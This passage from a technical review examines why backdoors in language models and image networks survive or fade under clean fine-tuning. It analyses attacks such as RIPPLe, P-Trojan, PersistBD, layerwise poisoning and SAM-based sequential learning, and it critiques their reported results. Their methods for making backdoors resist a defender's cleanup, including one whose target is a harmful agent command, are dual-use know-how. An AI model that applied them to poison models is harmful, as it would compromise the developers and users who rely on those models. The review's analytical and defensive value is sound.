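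In agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, ordinary backdoors had a compatibility between −0.135 and −0.079. Clean SFT weakened all three, as expected from the negative sign. Zhan and colleagues had trained these backdoors on pairs of triggered and clean examples, so one would also expect negative values from a compromise between two losses.

To study the two factors separately, Zhan and colleagues trained two low-rank adapters for one backdoored model. One adapter lowered the backdoor loss, and the other made the backdoor more compatible with clean training. By adding the adapters in different proportions, they produced models with different values of S and C. They then ran the same clean SFT on each model at least twice and compared models that differed in one factor but had nearly the same value of the other.

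The strength of a backdoor made a large difference to its ASR after SFT. Among models with compatibility near zero (−0.009 to 0.008), the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest had up to 95%. The effect of compatibility was less regular. In two groups of models, with strengths of 12.8 to 13.0 and 14.5 to 14.8, the ASR after SFT generally rose with compatibility but sometimes dipped.

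The effect of strength is larger than the expansion alone would suggest. A strength of 11 corresponds to a backdoor loss of about 0.00002, and a strength of 14 to about 0.0000008. Both models would produce the target behaviour almost every time, and if clean training added 0.5 to each loss, the two losses would still be nearly equal.

A likely explanation is that clean training weakens a backdoor by lowering the log-odds of the target behaviour. When the loss is very small, S is almost equal to these log-odds, so a strength of 13 means odds of about 440,000 to 1. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that clean training lowers the log-odds of every backdoor by 12. A backdoor that starts at 11 ends at −1, which gives the target behaviour a probability of 27%. One that starts at 14 ends at 2, with a probability of 88%. If this explanation is right, a stronger backdoor can lose more log-odds before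 it stops working, but the ASR at release does not show this difference because it is already close to 100%.

Curvature may also explain part of the effect of strength. The usual loss function tends to flatten as a model becomes nearly certain of an output, so further training on the backdoor can lower both the loss and the curvature. Zhan and colleagues did not control for curvature in their comparisons, and they acknowledge that their adapters separate strength and compatibility only approximately. The sweeps therefore show that models with stronger backdoors retain more of the backdoor, but not which property of those models is responsible.

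There is also reason to be cautious about the percentages. The sweeps used partially overlapping data. With that data, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent had an ASR of 40% after SFT, twice as high as with separate data. Zhan and colleagues also calculated compatibility from the same clean data they later used for SFT, whereas a real poisoner would have to estimate it from other data.

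Clean fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients are positively aligned. Cui and colleagues compared these gradients for an ordinary BadNets backdoor in a language model and found a cosine similarity of 0.20. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, so the two gradients agreed slightly, yet the ASR fell to 70% after clean fine-tuning. They describe the gradients as conflicting, but a positive value means that a small enough clean fine-tuning step should strengthen the backdoor. Curvature could explain the drop in ASR, as in the last row of the table. Another possible reason is that they measured gradients with respect to the model's final internal representation of the text, not its weights, and the alignment can differ between the two.

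### Sharp and flat regions

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on curvature. They shifted the weights of backdoored language models by controlled amounts along two perpendicular directions and measured the effect on the backdoor. They found that conventional poisoning often leaves the backdoor in a narrow basin, a region of low backdoor loss with steep sides, and that even the modest drift caused by clean SFT can carry the weights out of it. They then designed an attack, BAD-BOOM, to widen the basin.

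They also argue that backdoor behaviour typically depends on a small number of highly sensitive parameters. This fits the two-weight example, where the change in one weight caused almost all the damage. Clean training can remove a backdoor by shifting a few sensitive weights, even if small changes to a billion others would make no difference to it.

Earlier work on image classifiers had similar findings. Rahnavard (2024) and co-authors reported that poisoned training data leads a network to a sharper minimum than clean data does. Pham, Ta and colleagues, in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, evaluated networks along the straight line between a backdoored network's weights and its weights after clean fine-tuning. Toward the fine-tuned end, the backdoor loss gradually rose and the ASR fell to nearly zero, while the loss and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

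The test by Pham and colleagues covers the direction that fine-tuning actually takes, which is an advantage over moving the weights in directions the experimenter chooses. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how much the direction can matter in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They studied ordinary abilities, such as mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests, in models without backdoors. Small movements in most random directions left performance unchanged. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that this was true of more than 90% of directions at the distance they tested. In the worst direction, however, even a short movement destroyed every ability.

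Fine-tuning fell between these extremes, and the result depended on the training data. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B towards a version fine-tuned on data similar to its original training data, its safety behaviour held up about as well as it did in random directions. The safe region was narrower when they moved the model towards a version fine-tuned on less similar data. If backdoors follow the same pattern, two fine-tuning runs on clean data could move a model equally far but remove very different amounts of the backdoor.

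Model size may matter too. Chen and colleagues found that the stable regions grew with model size and were hard to see in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, so their backdoors might be unusually fragile. But a larger model could have wide stable regions for its ordinary abilities and still have a narrow one for a backdoor it learned from a few examples.

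The two studies also measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted correct and incorrect answers, and they note that the steep-sided basins largely disappear if one instead measures the probability of each answer, which changes smoothly. Similarly, the backdoor loss can rise through much of clean training without affecting the ASR, until another output becomes more likely than the target behaviour and the trigger suddenly stops working.

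### Thousands of steps

The expansion describes one small step, but the clean SFT in the agent experiments took 3,000 steps. Zhan and colleagues point out that gradient directions and higher-order effects can change during training, so the values of S and C at release cannot predict its whole course. Their agents' ASR went up and down during SFT instead of falling steadily.

It is unclear how quickly the relation between clean and triggered examples changes. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* found that the similarity of two inputs, measured by their gradients, stayed fairly stable throughout training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that a network learns in distinct stages and that one example's influence on another can change sign from one stage to another. They confirmed this in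 a small artificial model. If it also happens when large models are fine-tuned, clean data that weakens a backdoor at first could later strengthen it, or the reverse.

The expansion also assumes that each step follows the clean gradient exactly. Adam, a common optimizer that Kurita and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT, rescales the step separately for each weight, so the actual step can point in a noticeably different direction from the gradient. The sign of g_b·g_c may then no longer show whether the step strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

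The clean gradient also changes as the model learns the clean data. Both the inner product and the curvature term depend on this gradient, so a backdoor should erode more slowly once the model fits its clean examples well. A further experiment by Zhan and colleagues is consistent with this. They continued SFT on the same data for another 3,100 steps, and the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter agent fell only from 20% to 17%. They then took a copy saved near the end of that run and trained it for 3,100 steps on new data, and its ASR fell to 2%. The new data consisted of failed attempts at programming tasks, while the original data contained only successful ones, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

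Too little clean training can also leave a backdoor largely intact, because the weights do not move far enough. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor defence for image classifiers when the defender has little clean data. But Pham and colleagues removed conventional backdoors with a small clean dataset. The number of clean examples therefore does not determine the result alone, since the learning rate, the number of steps and the shape of the backdoor's basin also affect whether the weights leave it.

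## Aligning the backdoor with the clean task

Clean training weakens a backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients point in opposing directions. The poisoner can't choose the clean trainer's data, but can prepare the backdoor so that the two gradients conflict less. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues added a penalty for this conflict to the poisoning loss. In 2026 Cui and colleagues kept the usual loss and instead searched for a trigger whose gradient already aligns with the clean one.

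### One optimization problem inside another

A poisoner who expects clean fine-tuning wants the trigger to work afterwards. Kurita and colleagues wrote this aim as

θ_P = arg min L_b(FT(θ))

Here θ_P are the released weights, L_b is the backdoor loss, and FT(θ) are the weights the clean trainer gets by fine-tuning from θ. Fine-tuning is itself a search for weights with a low clean loss, L_c, so the poisoner's optimization problem contains another one.

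To solve this directly, the poisoner would have to work out how every small change to the released weights affects the result of a complete fine-tuning run, and guess the clean trainer's learning rate, optimizer and often data. Plain poisoning, as in BadNets, ignores the inner problem and minimizes the backdoor loss at release. Kurita and colleagues expected that, with this shortcut, clean fine-tuning might overwrite the backdoor and the poisoned training might damage the abilities that made the model worth downloading.

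RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, considers only the first step of clean fine-tuning. To first order, that step raises the backdoor loss if the inner product of the two gradients, g_b·g_c, is negative. The poisoner therefore minimizes

L_b(θ) + λ max(0, −g_b·g_c)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example with two weights, the clean gradient was (1, 1). A backdoor gradient of (−0.5, −0.5) has an inner product of −1 with it, so the penalty is λ. With a backdoor gradient of (0.5, 0.5), the inner product is +1 and the penalty is zero. RIPPLe discourages conflict between the gradients but doesn't reward further agreement once the conflict is gone.

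A poisoner who lacks the clean trainer's data computes g_c on a similar dataset. Kurita and colleagues also treated g_c as a constant when they calculated how the penalty changes with the weights. This avoids some second derivatives that take a lot of computation, and it did no harm in preliminary experiments.

The penalty depends only on the gradients at the released weights, so it ignores the curvature of the backdoor loss. It is zero wherever g_b is zero, including at the bottom of a narrow basin. A model with zero penalty can therefore still lose its backdoor after a few large fine-tuning steps.

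Kurita and colleagues combined RIPPLe with embedding surgery, which they perform before the poisoned training. They pick words that a simple classifier associates with the target label, such as words of praise, and replace the trigger word's embedding with the average of theirs. The trigger therefore starts out with a meaning that the model already connects to the target label. Because the trigger is a rare word, clean fine-tuning should barely change its embedding. The clean task also requires the model to keep treating words of praise as positive. Embedding surgery may therefore align the backdoor with clean training too, although Kurita and colleagues describe it as a good starting point for RIPPLe.

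### The 2020 results

In the experiments, the clean trainer fine-tuned all of BERT's weights for one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), detecting toxic posts (OffensEval) or detecting spam emails (Enron). The target labels were "positive", "not toxic" and "not spam". The last two could let an attacker get a message past a filter. The poisoner trained either on the clean trainer's dataset or, in the domain-shift setting, on another dataset for the same task.

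The table shows the label flip rate after clean fine-tuning with the default recipe, a standard BERT recipe with a low learning rate. Models that were never backdoored had flip rates of 4.2% on sentiment, 7.3% on toxicity and 0.4% on spam.

| Clean trainer's data | Poisoner's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with embedding surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
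| SST-2 (sentiment) | IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Yelp | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Amazon | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OffensEval (toxicity) | OffensEval | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| OffensEval (toxicity) | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| OffensEval (toxicity) | Twitter | 79.5% | 87.1% | 100% |
| Enron (spam) | Enron | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Enron (spam) | Lingspam | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

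RIPPLe's most striking success came with IMDb as the poisoner's data, where it raised the flip rate from 14.5% to 99.8%. But in the other three sentiment settings, plain poisoning also flipped every label, so the default fine-tuning recipe was too mild to show any difference between the methods.

The IMDb comparison also has weaknesses. Kurita and colleagues tuned their methods on IMDb, and they gave plain poisoning only a quarter as many training steps as RIPPLe because longer plain poisoning hurt clean accuracy. Even with this shorter training, the model given plain poisoning on IMDb reached only 83.1% clean accuracy after fine-tuning, about ten points less than a model without a backdoor, so it had problems beyond the loss of its backdoor.

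When the sentiment tests were repeated on another language model, XLNet, plain poisoning with IMDb kept a flip rate of 94.9%. Plain poisoning did worst with Yelp this time, at 50.5%, while RIPPLe reached at least 97% with every dataset. On this evidence, plain poisoning often survives gentle fine-tuning but sometimes fails badly, and RIPPLe makes these failures less likely.

The toxicity results separate the two techniques' effects more clearly. Under domain shift, RIPPLe added 6 to 8 points to plain poisoning, and embedding surgery added another 13 to 16. When Kurita and colleagues used a harsher clean fine-tuning recipe, RIPPLe with surgery beat surgery alone in all four sentiment settings and beat surgery with plain poisoning in three. Surgery worked much less well after RIPPLe than before it.

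The trigger can be a real name instead of a nonsense word. In one test, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers for the label "positive", and the flip rate after clean fine-tuning was 100%. An attacker would not need to insert anything into the input, because customers who complained about one of the companies would usually set off the backdoor by naming it.

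RIPPLe did much worse in an independent test. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, left out embedding surgery and used a clean learning rate five times as high. On sentiment tasks, RIPPLe's flip rates were 11.5% to 24.5%, compared with 11.0% to 17.7% for plain poisoning and about 9% for models without a backdoor. This fits how the penalty works, since it deals with the direction of a small first step and offers little protection against large ones.

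### Why spam resists

The high flip rates for plain poisoning on spam are misleading. The classifiers flipped about 97% of labels, but their macro F1 on clean emails was 41.0, compared with 99.0 without poisoning. Macro F1 averages the scores for each class, so a classifier that labelled every email "not spam" would score zero on the spam class and about 41 overall if 70% of the emails were legitimate. The score was 41.0 for both of the poisoner's datasets, so both classifiers probably gave nearly every email the same label. They would then let spam through with or without the trigger, so no user would keep them.

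RIPPLe had the opposite problem. At the penalty weight that worked for sentiment, the model did not learn the backdoor at all. Kurita and colleagues cut the weight by a factor of 10,000, but with known data the flip rate was still only 0.4%, the same as without a backdoor. When the poisoner used Lingspam, the flip rate was 24.5%, but macro F1 fell to 68.1. Only RIPPLe with embedding surgery and known data produced a usable spam backdoor, which flipped 57.8% of labels and lowered macro F1 by 0.2 points.

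Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam emails contain very strong evidence that they are spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. The trigger has to outweigh all of it. It is less likely that long emails diluted the trigger, because they inserted 30 trigger words into each email, three into each toxic post and one into each film review. Given the average text lengths, trigger words made up about one word in eleven in all three tasks.

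Strong evidence for the correct label could also explain why the penalty prevented the model from learning the backdoor. A spam email with a trigger still has all the features that identify it as spam in the clean task. To label it "not spam", the model has to override those features, and training steps that teach this are likely to conflict with the clean gradient. If nearly every way of learning the backdoor causes such conflict, penalizing conflict leaves the model few ways to learn it.

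However, Li and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning on spam data does not always remove the backdoor. When both the poisoner and the clean trainer used Lingspam, a dataset based on a linguists' mailing list, the RIPPLe backdoor kept a flip rate of 85.2%. When the clean trainer used Enron, the flip rate was 20.4% if the poisoner had also used Enron and 1.6% if the poisoner had used Lingspam. Li and colleagues repeat the explanation that spam has obvious signals. But unpoisoned BERT separated spam from legitimate email slightly better on Lingspam than on Enron, so the signals in Lingspam must be at least as clear. Lingspam is also much smaller, so three passes through it involve far fewer training steps, which may partly explain why the backdoor survived.

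Plain poisoning did slightly better than RIPPLe in three of Li and colleagues' four spam settings, and the clean performance of both stayed close to normal. The gradient penalty therefore seems to help little on spam without embedding surgery.

### Choosing a trigger that agrees with the clean task

P-Trojan (Cui et al., AAAI 2026) optimizes the trigger and leaves the poisoning loss unchanged. The poisoner starts with an ordinary language model and searches for a short sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) that brings the backdoor gradient as close as possible to the clean gradient. The poisoner then plants the backdoor with ordinary SFT on a mixture of clean and triggered examples.

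The search maximizes the cosine similarity

s = G_b·G_c / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

G_b measures how the backdoor loss would change if the model's final internal representation of a triggered prompt changed slightly. G_c is the same quantity for the clean loss and clean prompts. Cui and colleagues use these gradients instead of gradients with respect to the weights because a language model has billions of weights, so comparing weight gradients takes a lot of computation and, they argue, is unreliable. G_b and G_c can agree even when the corresponding weight gradients do not.

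The search also takes place before the poisoned training, so it measures gradient agreement in a model that has no backdoor yet. By the time clean fine-tuning starts, the poisoned SFT has changed the weights, and the two gradients may no longer agree as well. RIPPLe, by contrast, keeps comparing the two gradients while it plants the backdoor.

The ordinary BadNets backdoor whose ASR fell to 70% had a similarity of 0.20. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues conclude that alignment preserves the backdoor, but a comparison of two triggers is weak evidence for that, because the optimized trigger may have other advantages.

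BadNet-CE, another of their baselines, is a better comparison. It also optimizes the trigger, but only to make the target response more likely, ignoring the clean gradient. It kept an ASR of 91% in the smallest model, so most of P-Trojan's 30-point advantage over BadNets there may come from having an optimized trigger of any kind. Cui and colleagues do not report BadNet-CE's gradient similarity, so we can't tell whether it happened to be well aligned too.

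### What the theory covers

Cui and colleagues support P-Trojan with two bounds. The first limits the gap between the backdoor loss and the clean loss:

|L_b − L_c| ≤ βD√(2 − 2s)

Here β is an upper limit on the gradients and D is the width of the representation space. If s were 1, the two losses would be equal, and any training that kept the clean loss low would also keep the backdoor loss low. For the measured similarities the effect is modest, since raising s from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the bound by 29%.

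The bound also fails in some cases. Two gradients with lengths 2 and 1 that point the same way have a similarity of 1, so the formula allows no gap between the losses. But the two losses change at different rates, so they cannot stay equal. The proof in Cui and colleagues' appendix replaces both lengths with the same upper limit. That step is safe if the lengths are equal or the similarity s is at most 0.5, but P-Trojan's similarity was 0.60.

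Their second bound concerns the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + ½βΔ² − νGΔs

where δ is the change in the weights, Δ is the size of that change, and β, ν and G are positive constants. This is close to the Taylor expansion for one clean step, with a worst-case value for the curvature. The proof takes δ to be a single step along the clean gradient, and the result assumes that the clean loss on the attacked task stays the same or falls.

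The bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only while Δ is below 2νGs/β. Raising the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 triples this distance, which helps P-Trojan. Beyond that distance, the loss may rise even if the gradients are perfectly aligned. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some extra persistence when the clean fine-tuning is on the attacked task. It does not guarantee persistence through a long run on a different task, which may follow quite different gradients and damage the model's performance on the attacked task.

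### Persistence in three small models

Cui and colleagues tested P-Trojan on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Each cell in the table gives three ASRs: at release, after clean training on SST-2 (the cleanup stage), and after further training on mathematics and programming (the cross-task stage).

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
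|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% → 70% → 10% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| BadEdit | 69% → 48% → 51% | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

BadNets in Qwen2.5-1.5B and BadEdit in all three models were weak before clean fine-tuning, so P-Trojan's lead over them reflects a stronger initial backdoor as well as better persistence.

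BadNet-CE is a fairer comparison because its ASR started at 100% in all three models. After both clean stages, its ASR was between 15% and 29%, while P-Trojan's was at least 99%. This is the best evidence that choosing a trigger for gradient agreement helps a backdoor survive clean fine-tuning more than choosing one for a low backdoor loss does.

P-Trojan also survived several changes to the procedure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its ASR was 98% when the cross-task stage came before cleanup, and 100% when the clean trainer used SST-5, a version of the sentiment task with five labels instead of two. Cui and colleagues also planted a backdoor with mathematics problems instead of film reviews, and its ASR stayed at 100% through both clean stages. The attack therefore does not require the attacked task to be a two-way classification.

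However, the cross-task results are less impressive than they appear, because the clean trainer for the two larger models mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 reviews into the cross-task data. The attack relies on this kind of data to reinforce the backdoor. Without these reviews, the ASR in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from near-perfect to 67%, which is still high.

Cui and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-1.5B do not fully support their claim that P-Trojan preserves clean accuracy. After the cross-task stage, the P-Trojan model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor and 54% to 55% for the other backdoored models. Its accuracy on SST-2 was also about six points lower than the clean model's. A developer who trained both would probably notice the difference. The loss of accuracy does not seem to be inherent in the attack, though, since the model solved 58% of the problems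 when the two stages were reversed.

The target behaviour, a fixed refusal, probably makes the attack easier because the model can learn to give the same short sentence for every input without taking the content of the prompt into account. The harm is also fairly mild, because the user sees at once that the model has not answered. A poisoner who wanted subtly insecure code would need an output that fits each new context, and P-Trojan's results do not show whether such a backdoor would survive clean fine-tuning equally well.

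The poisoner in these tests also had favorable conditions. According to Cui and colleagues' appendix, 40% of the poisoned training data contained the trigger, which is realistic only for someone who trains the model themselves. The triggers were 3 to 15 tokens long, while SST-2 texts average only about 11 words by Kurita and colleagues' count, so the longer triggers made up a large part of the input. BadNets and BadNet-CE had the same advantages, so the comparison between the methods is still fair. But the figures of 99% and 100% come from short texts and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and may not hold for longer inputs and larger models.

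### P-Trojan in a software agent

Zhan and colleagues tested P-Trojan under different conditions, adapting it to a software agent with 7 billion parameters and using a particular harmful command as the target behaviour. They compared it with an ordinary backdoor and with their own method, PersistBD, which keeps the trigger fixed and trains the backdoored model further before release to make the backdoor last. Each model then went through the same clean SFT.

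| Trigger | Ordinary poisoning | With PersistBD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 80% |
| Optimized with P-Trojan | 52% | 100% |

With ordinary poisoning, the optimized trigger raised the ASR after SFT by only 12 points, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 test inputs per model. P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence in small models therefore did not carry over to this agent. Zhan and colleagues adapted a rival method to a setting it was not designed for, so another implementation might do better. The agent's inputs were also much longer than film reviews, and the clean SFT ran for thousands of steps, during which any initial agreement between gradients could easily disappear.

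P-Trojan may also have helped less because it optimizes only the direction of the backdoor gradient. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size, and the search does not try to lower the backdoor loss. In Zhan and colleagues' earlier experiments, the backdoor's strength at release strongly affected its persistence. PersistBD trains for both strength and gradient compatibility, and with the ordinary trigger it doubled the ASR.

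The two methods worked best together. With PersistBD, the optimized trigger raised the ASR from 80% to 100%, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of test inputs. A poisoner can apparently gain from choosing the trigger and gain further from training the weights. All four figures come from the same partially overlapping data as the strength and compatibility sweeps. Zhan and colleagues have not repeated the comparison with separate data, and they did not test P-Trojan after RL.

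## Placing the backdoor where fine-tuning changes little

Gradient alignment helps a backdoor only while the clean gradient points in the direction the poisoner expected. A poisoner can also try to make that direction matter less. The backdoor survives if clean fine-tuning hardly changes the weights it depends on, or if the backdoor loss is so flat around the released weights that even large weight changes barely weaken it. Attackers have tried both, placing backdoors in a network's early layers, in its internal representations and in flat regions of the loss, and choosing triggers that the model processes differently from ordinary inputs. Each attack depends on an assumption about what the clean trainer will do.

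### Early layers

*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced the latent backdoor, which targets users who download a "teacher" network and adapt it into a "student" with classes of their own. The poisoner picks a target class that the teacher lacks but the student will probably have, such as the face of someone a company may later add to its entry system. The poisoner collects images of that class, retrains the teacher to recognize it, and plants the backdoor. The poisoner then modifies the classification layer to remove the class from the teacher's outputs.

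The released teacher cannot show the target behaviour because it has no label for the target class. The user completes the backdoor by training a student that includes this class. This works only if the poisoner correctly guesses one of the user's classes and the user keeps the layers that respond to the trigger frozen.

The second condition is essential. Jin and colleagues cite a drop in the attack's ASR from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes all layers. In their own tests, which used the image encoder CLIP and aerial photographs in 45 classes, the latent backdoor had an ASR of 2% both before and after fine-tuning. A trigger with no effect would have about the same ASR if the classes were equally common, since 1/45 is 2.2%.

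Low-rank adapters leave the original weights unchanged, but they may not restore the conditions this attack needs, because an adapter in an early layer still changes what that layer computes.

Li and colleagues, who ran the independent test of RIPPLe, wanted a backdoor that survives when the user trains every layer. They noted that fine-tuning changes a language model's upper layers much more than its lower ones. Ordinary poisoning calculates the loss from the last layer's output, so it puts most of the backdoor in the upper layers, which clean training will change most.

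Their method, layerwise weight poisoning, calculates a loss at every layer of BERT:

L = Σᵢ [L_p(F(ĥᵢ), t) + L_c(F(hᵢ), y)]

Here hᵢ is layer i's representation of a text without the trigger, ĥᵢ is its representation of the same text with the trigger, y is the correct label and t is the target label. L_p and L_c are the losses on triggered and clean texts, and F is a classification layer that all the layers share. This sum can be small only if even the lowest layers learn to respond to the trigger.

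Li and colleagues also tried a two-word trigger and trained the model to ignore either word on its own. The table shows the label flip rate after clean fine-tuning. Models without a backdoor had flip rates of about 9% on sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and below 1% on spam (Lingspam and Enron).

| Clean trainer's data | Poisoner's data | Ordinary poisoning | Layerwise poisoning | Layerwise, two-word trigger |
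|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 14.4% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 11.0% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 17.7% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 44.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 2.0% | 2.4% | 32.2% |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6% | 48.4% | 72.4% |

Layerwise poisoning clearly beat ordinary poisoning in five of the eight settings. The two-word trigger did even better on spam but slightly worse on sentiment. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn a connection between the two words, which fine-tuning does not easily erase. This explanation is doubtful because such a connection should also have helped on sentiment.

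The sentiment tests deliberately used a high learning rate. At a fifth of that rate, all the methods worked on SST-2. At 70% of that rate, ordinary poisoning and RIPPLe both fell below 50%, while layerwise poisoning held up better. A clean trainer could not raise the rate further, because the model no longer learned the clean task properly above the highest rate tested.

Li and colleagues then used each layer's representation to predict the label in a model that had been through clean fine-tuning. The backdoor had faded only in the top few layers, and the lower layers still responded strongly to the trigger. Early placement had therefore kept the model able to detect the trigger, but the upper layers have to turn that signal into the target label, and clean training can change how they do it. This probably explains why the flip rate on SST-2 was 56.5% and not close to 100%.

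Text length explains some of the other low figures. Li and colleagues poisoned a model on SST-2 and cleaned it on IMDB. When they inserted one trigger into each review, the model flipped only 15.0% of labels. With five triggers per review the rate was 40.4%, and with ten it was 55.7%. Much of the backdoor had survived the cleaning, but a single trigger had too little influence on a review of about 230 words.

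### Representations fixed before the task is known

Layerwise poisoning needs a target label, so the poisoner must know roughly what the user's task will be. Neuron-level attacks such as NeuBA avoid this by tying the trigger to a fixed internal representation v. If the user's classification layer has weights W and offsets b, the label scores for an input x with the trigger δ are

W h(x ⊕ δ) + b = Wv + b

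Here h is the model's representation of its input. The right-hand side does not depend on x, so every triggered input gets the same label. The poisoner can plant several triggers with different representations, hoping that one will produce a useful label.

The equation holds only if the trigger still produces v after clean fine-tuning, which changes the layers that calculate h. Jin and colleagues describe NeuBA as dependent on a partly frozen encoder, and their tests on fully fine-tuned image networks support this. Because NeuBA has no chosen target class, they measured how often a ResNet50 misclassified images with the trigger. The trigger had practically no effect. The error rate on the lymph-node images was 15.7% with the trigger and 15.6% without it, and on aerial photographs it was 12.7% with the trigger and 12.3% without it.

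In BERT, the NeuBA backdoor survived fine-tuning on film reviews but not on news topics or spam, possibly because some tasks change the model's representations more than others.

*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2026, reports better results for code encoders. These models, such as CodeBERT, convert source code into a list of numbers that developers use for later tasks. The poisoner releases a poisoned encoder, and users fine-tune it on their own clean data. Across three pretrained models and three software-engineering tasks, the average ASR reached 91.62%, while task performance fell by 1.26%.

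Users who check their own training data for poison would find nothing, because the backdoor was already in the encoder when they received it. The ASR is an average, and NeuBA's results on BERT show that such attacks can succeed on one task and fail on another.

### Flat regions

Instead of trying to keep the changes to the weights small, a poisoner can look for a region where larger changes do no harm. Conventional poisoning tends to leave the backdoor in a narrow basin of low loss, so an obvious remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions. SAM minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

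min over θ of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)]

where ε is a trial shift of the weights. In practice, each training step first shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights.

Pham and colleagues' sequential backdoor learning combines SAM with a rehearsal of the user's clean training. The poisoner first trains with SAM on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, then continues in small steps on clean images alone, usually with a continual-learning technique that limits forgetting. One such technique, by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, restricts changes to the weights that mattered most in the first stage. If the rehearsal succeeds, the model ends up in a region where it performs well on clean data and the backdoor still works.

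Pham and colleagues used the simple BadNets trigger to test the two components separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. All four models in the table had an ASR of at least 99.6% before cleaning. The last column shows results for a defence that itself uses SAM during fine-tuning.

| How the poisoner trained | ASR after gentler fine-tuning | ASR after stronger fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning with SAM |
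|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary poisoning with SAM | 28.6% | 3.1% | 99.99% |
| Sequential learning without SAM | 96.3% | 40.5% | 6.1% |
| Sequential learning with SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone hardly helped the backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning, although it did protect the backdoor when the defence also used SAM. The rehearsal helped much more against ordinary fine-tuning, but only the combination resisted all three cleaning methods. The combination still worked when Pham and colleagues cut the poisoning rate from 10% to 1%, with an ASR of 99.9% after the stronger fine-tuning.

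The rehearsal must use a low learning rate. At ten times the default rate, and without any technique to prevent forgetting, it removed the backdoor before the model was released, leaving an ASR of 7%. At the same higher rate, using the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues to limit forgetting kept the ASR at 82%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 85%, compared with about 92% at the default rate.

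The results were weaker on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After the stronger fine-tuning, sequentially trained BadNets backdoors had an ASR of 70% to 77%, compared with 10% for ordinary poisoning. But the same fine-tuning cut the ordinarily poisoned model's clean accuracy from 90% to 51%. A user would probably reject a model that had lost so much accuracy, so the 10% is weak evidence of what cleaning could achieve in practice.

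The attack also did so well for a simpler reason. Pham and colleagues found that the clean gradients at the start of fine-tuning were much smaller in their models than in conventionally poisoned ones. Their models had already trained on clean images from the same dataset and had little left to learn from more of them. Smaller gradients would move the weights less, whatever the shape of the basin. A new task would produce larger gradients, but in these experiments the poisoner and the clean trainer always used different parts of the same dataset.

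### Widening the region where it is narrowest

Zhao and colleagues test language models after a change of task. They argue that ordinary SAM suits these models poorly because backdoor behaviour depends on a few sensitive weights, while SAM applies one distance limit to all weights together. In a model with a billion weights, too little of the trial shift falls on the sensitive ones.

Suppose, for example, that 100 weights carry the backdoor and each has a gradient of 100, while a billion other weights each have a gradient of 1. SAM shifts every weight in proportion to its gradient. The squared gradients add up to 100 × 100² = 1 million for the backdoor weights and 1 billion for the rest. If SAM shifts the model by a total distance ρ, the backdoor weights therefore move a distance of only about 3% of ρ. Training can make the model robust to this shift and still leave the backdoor in a narrow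 basin.

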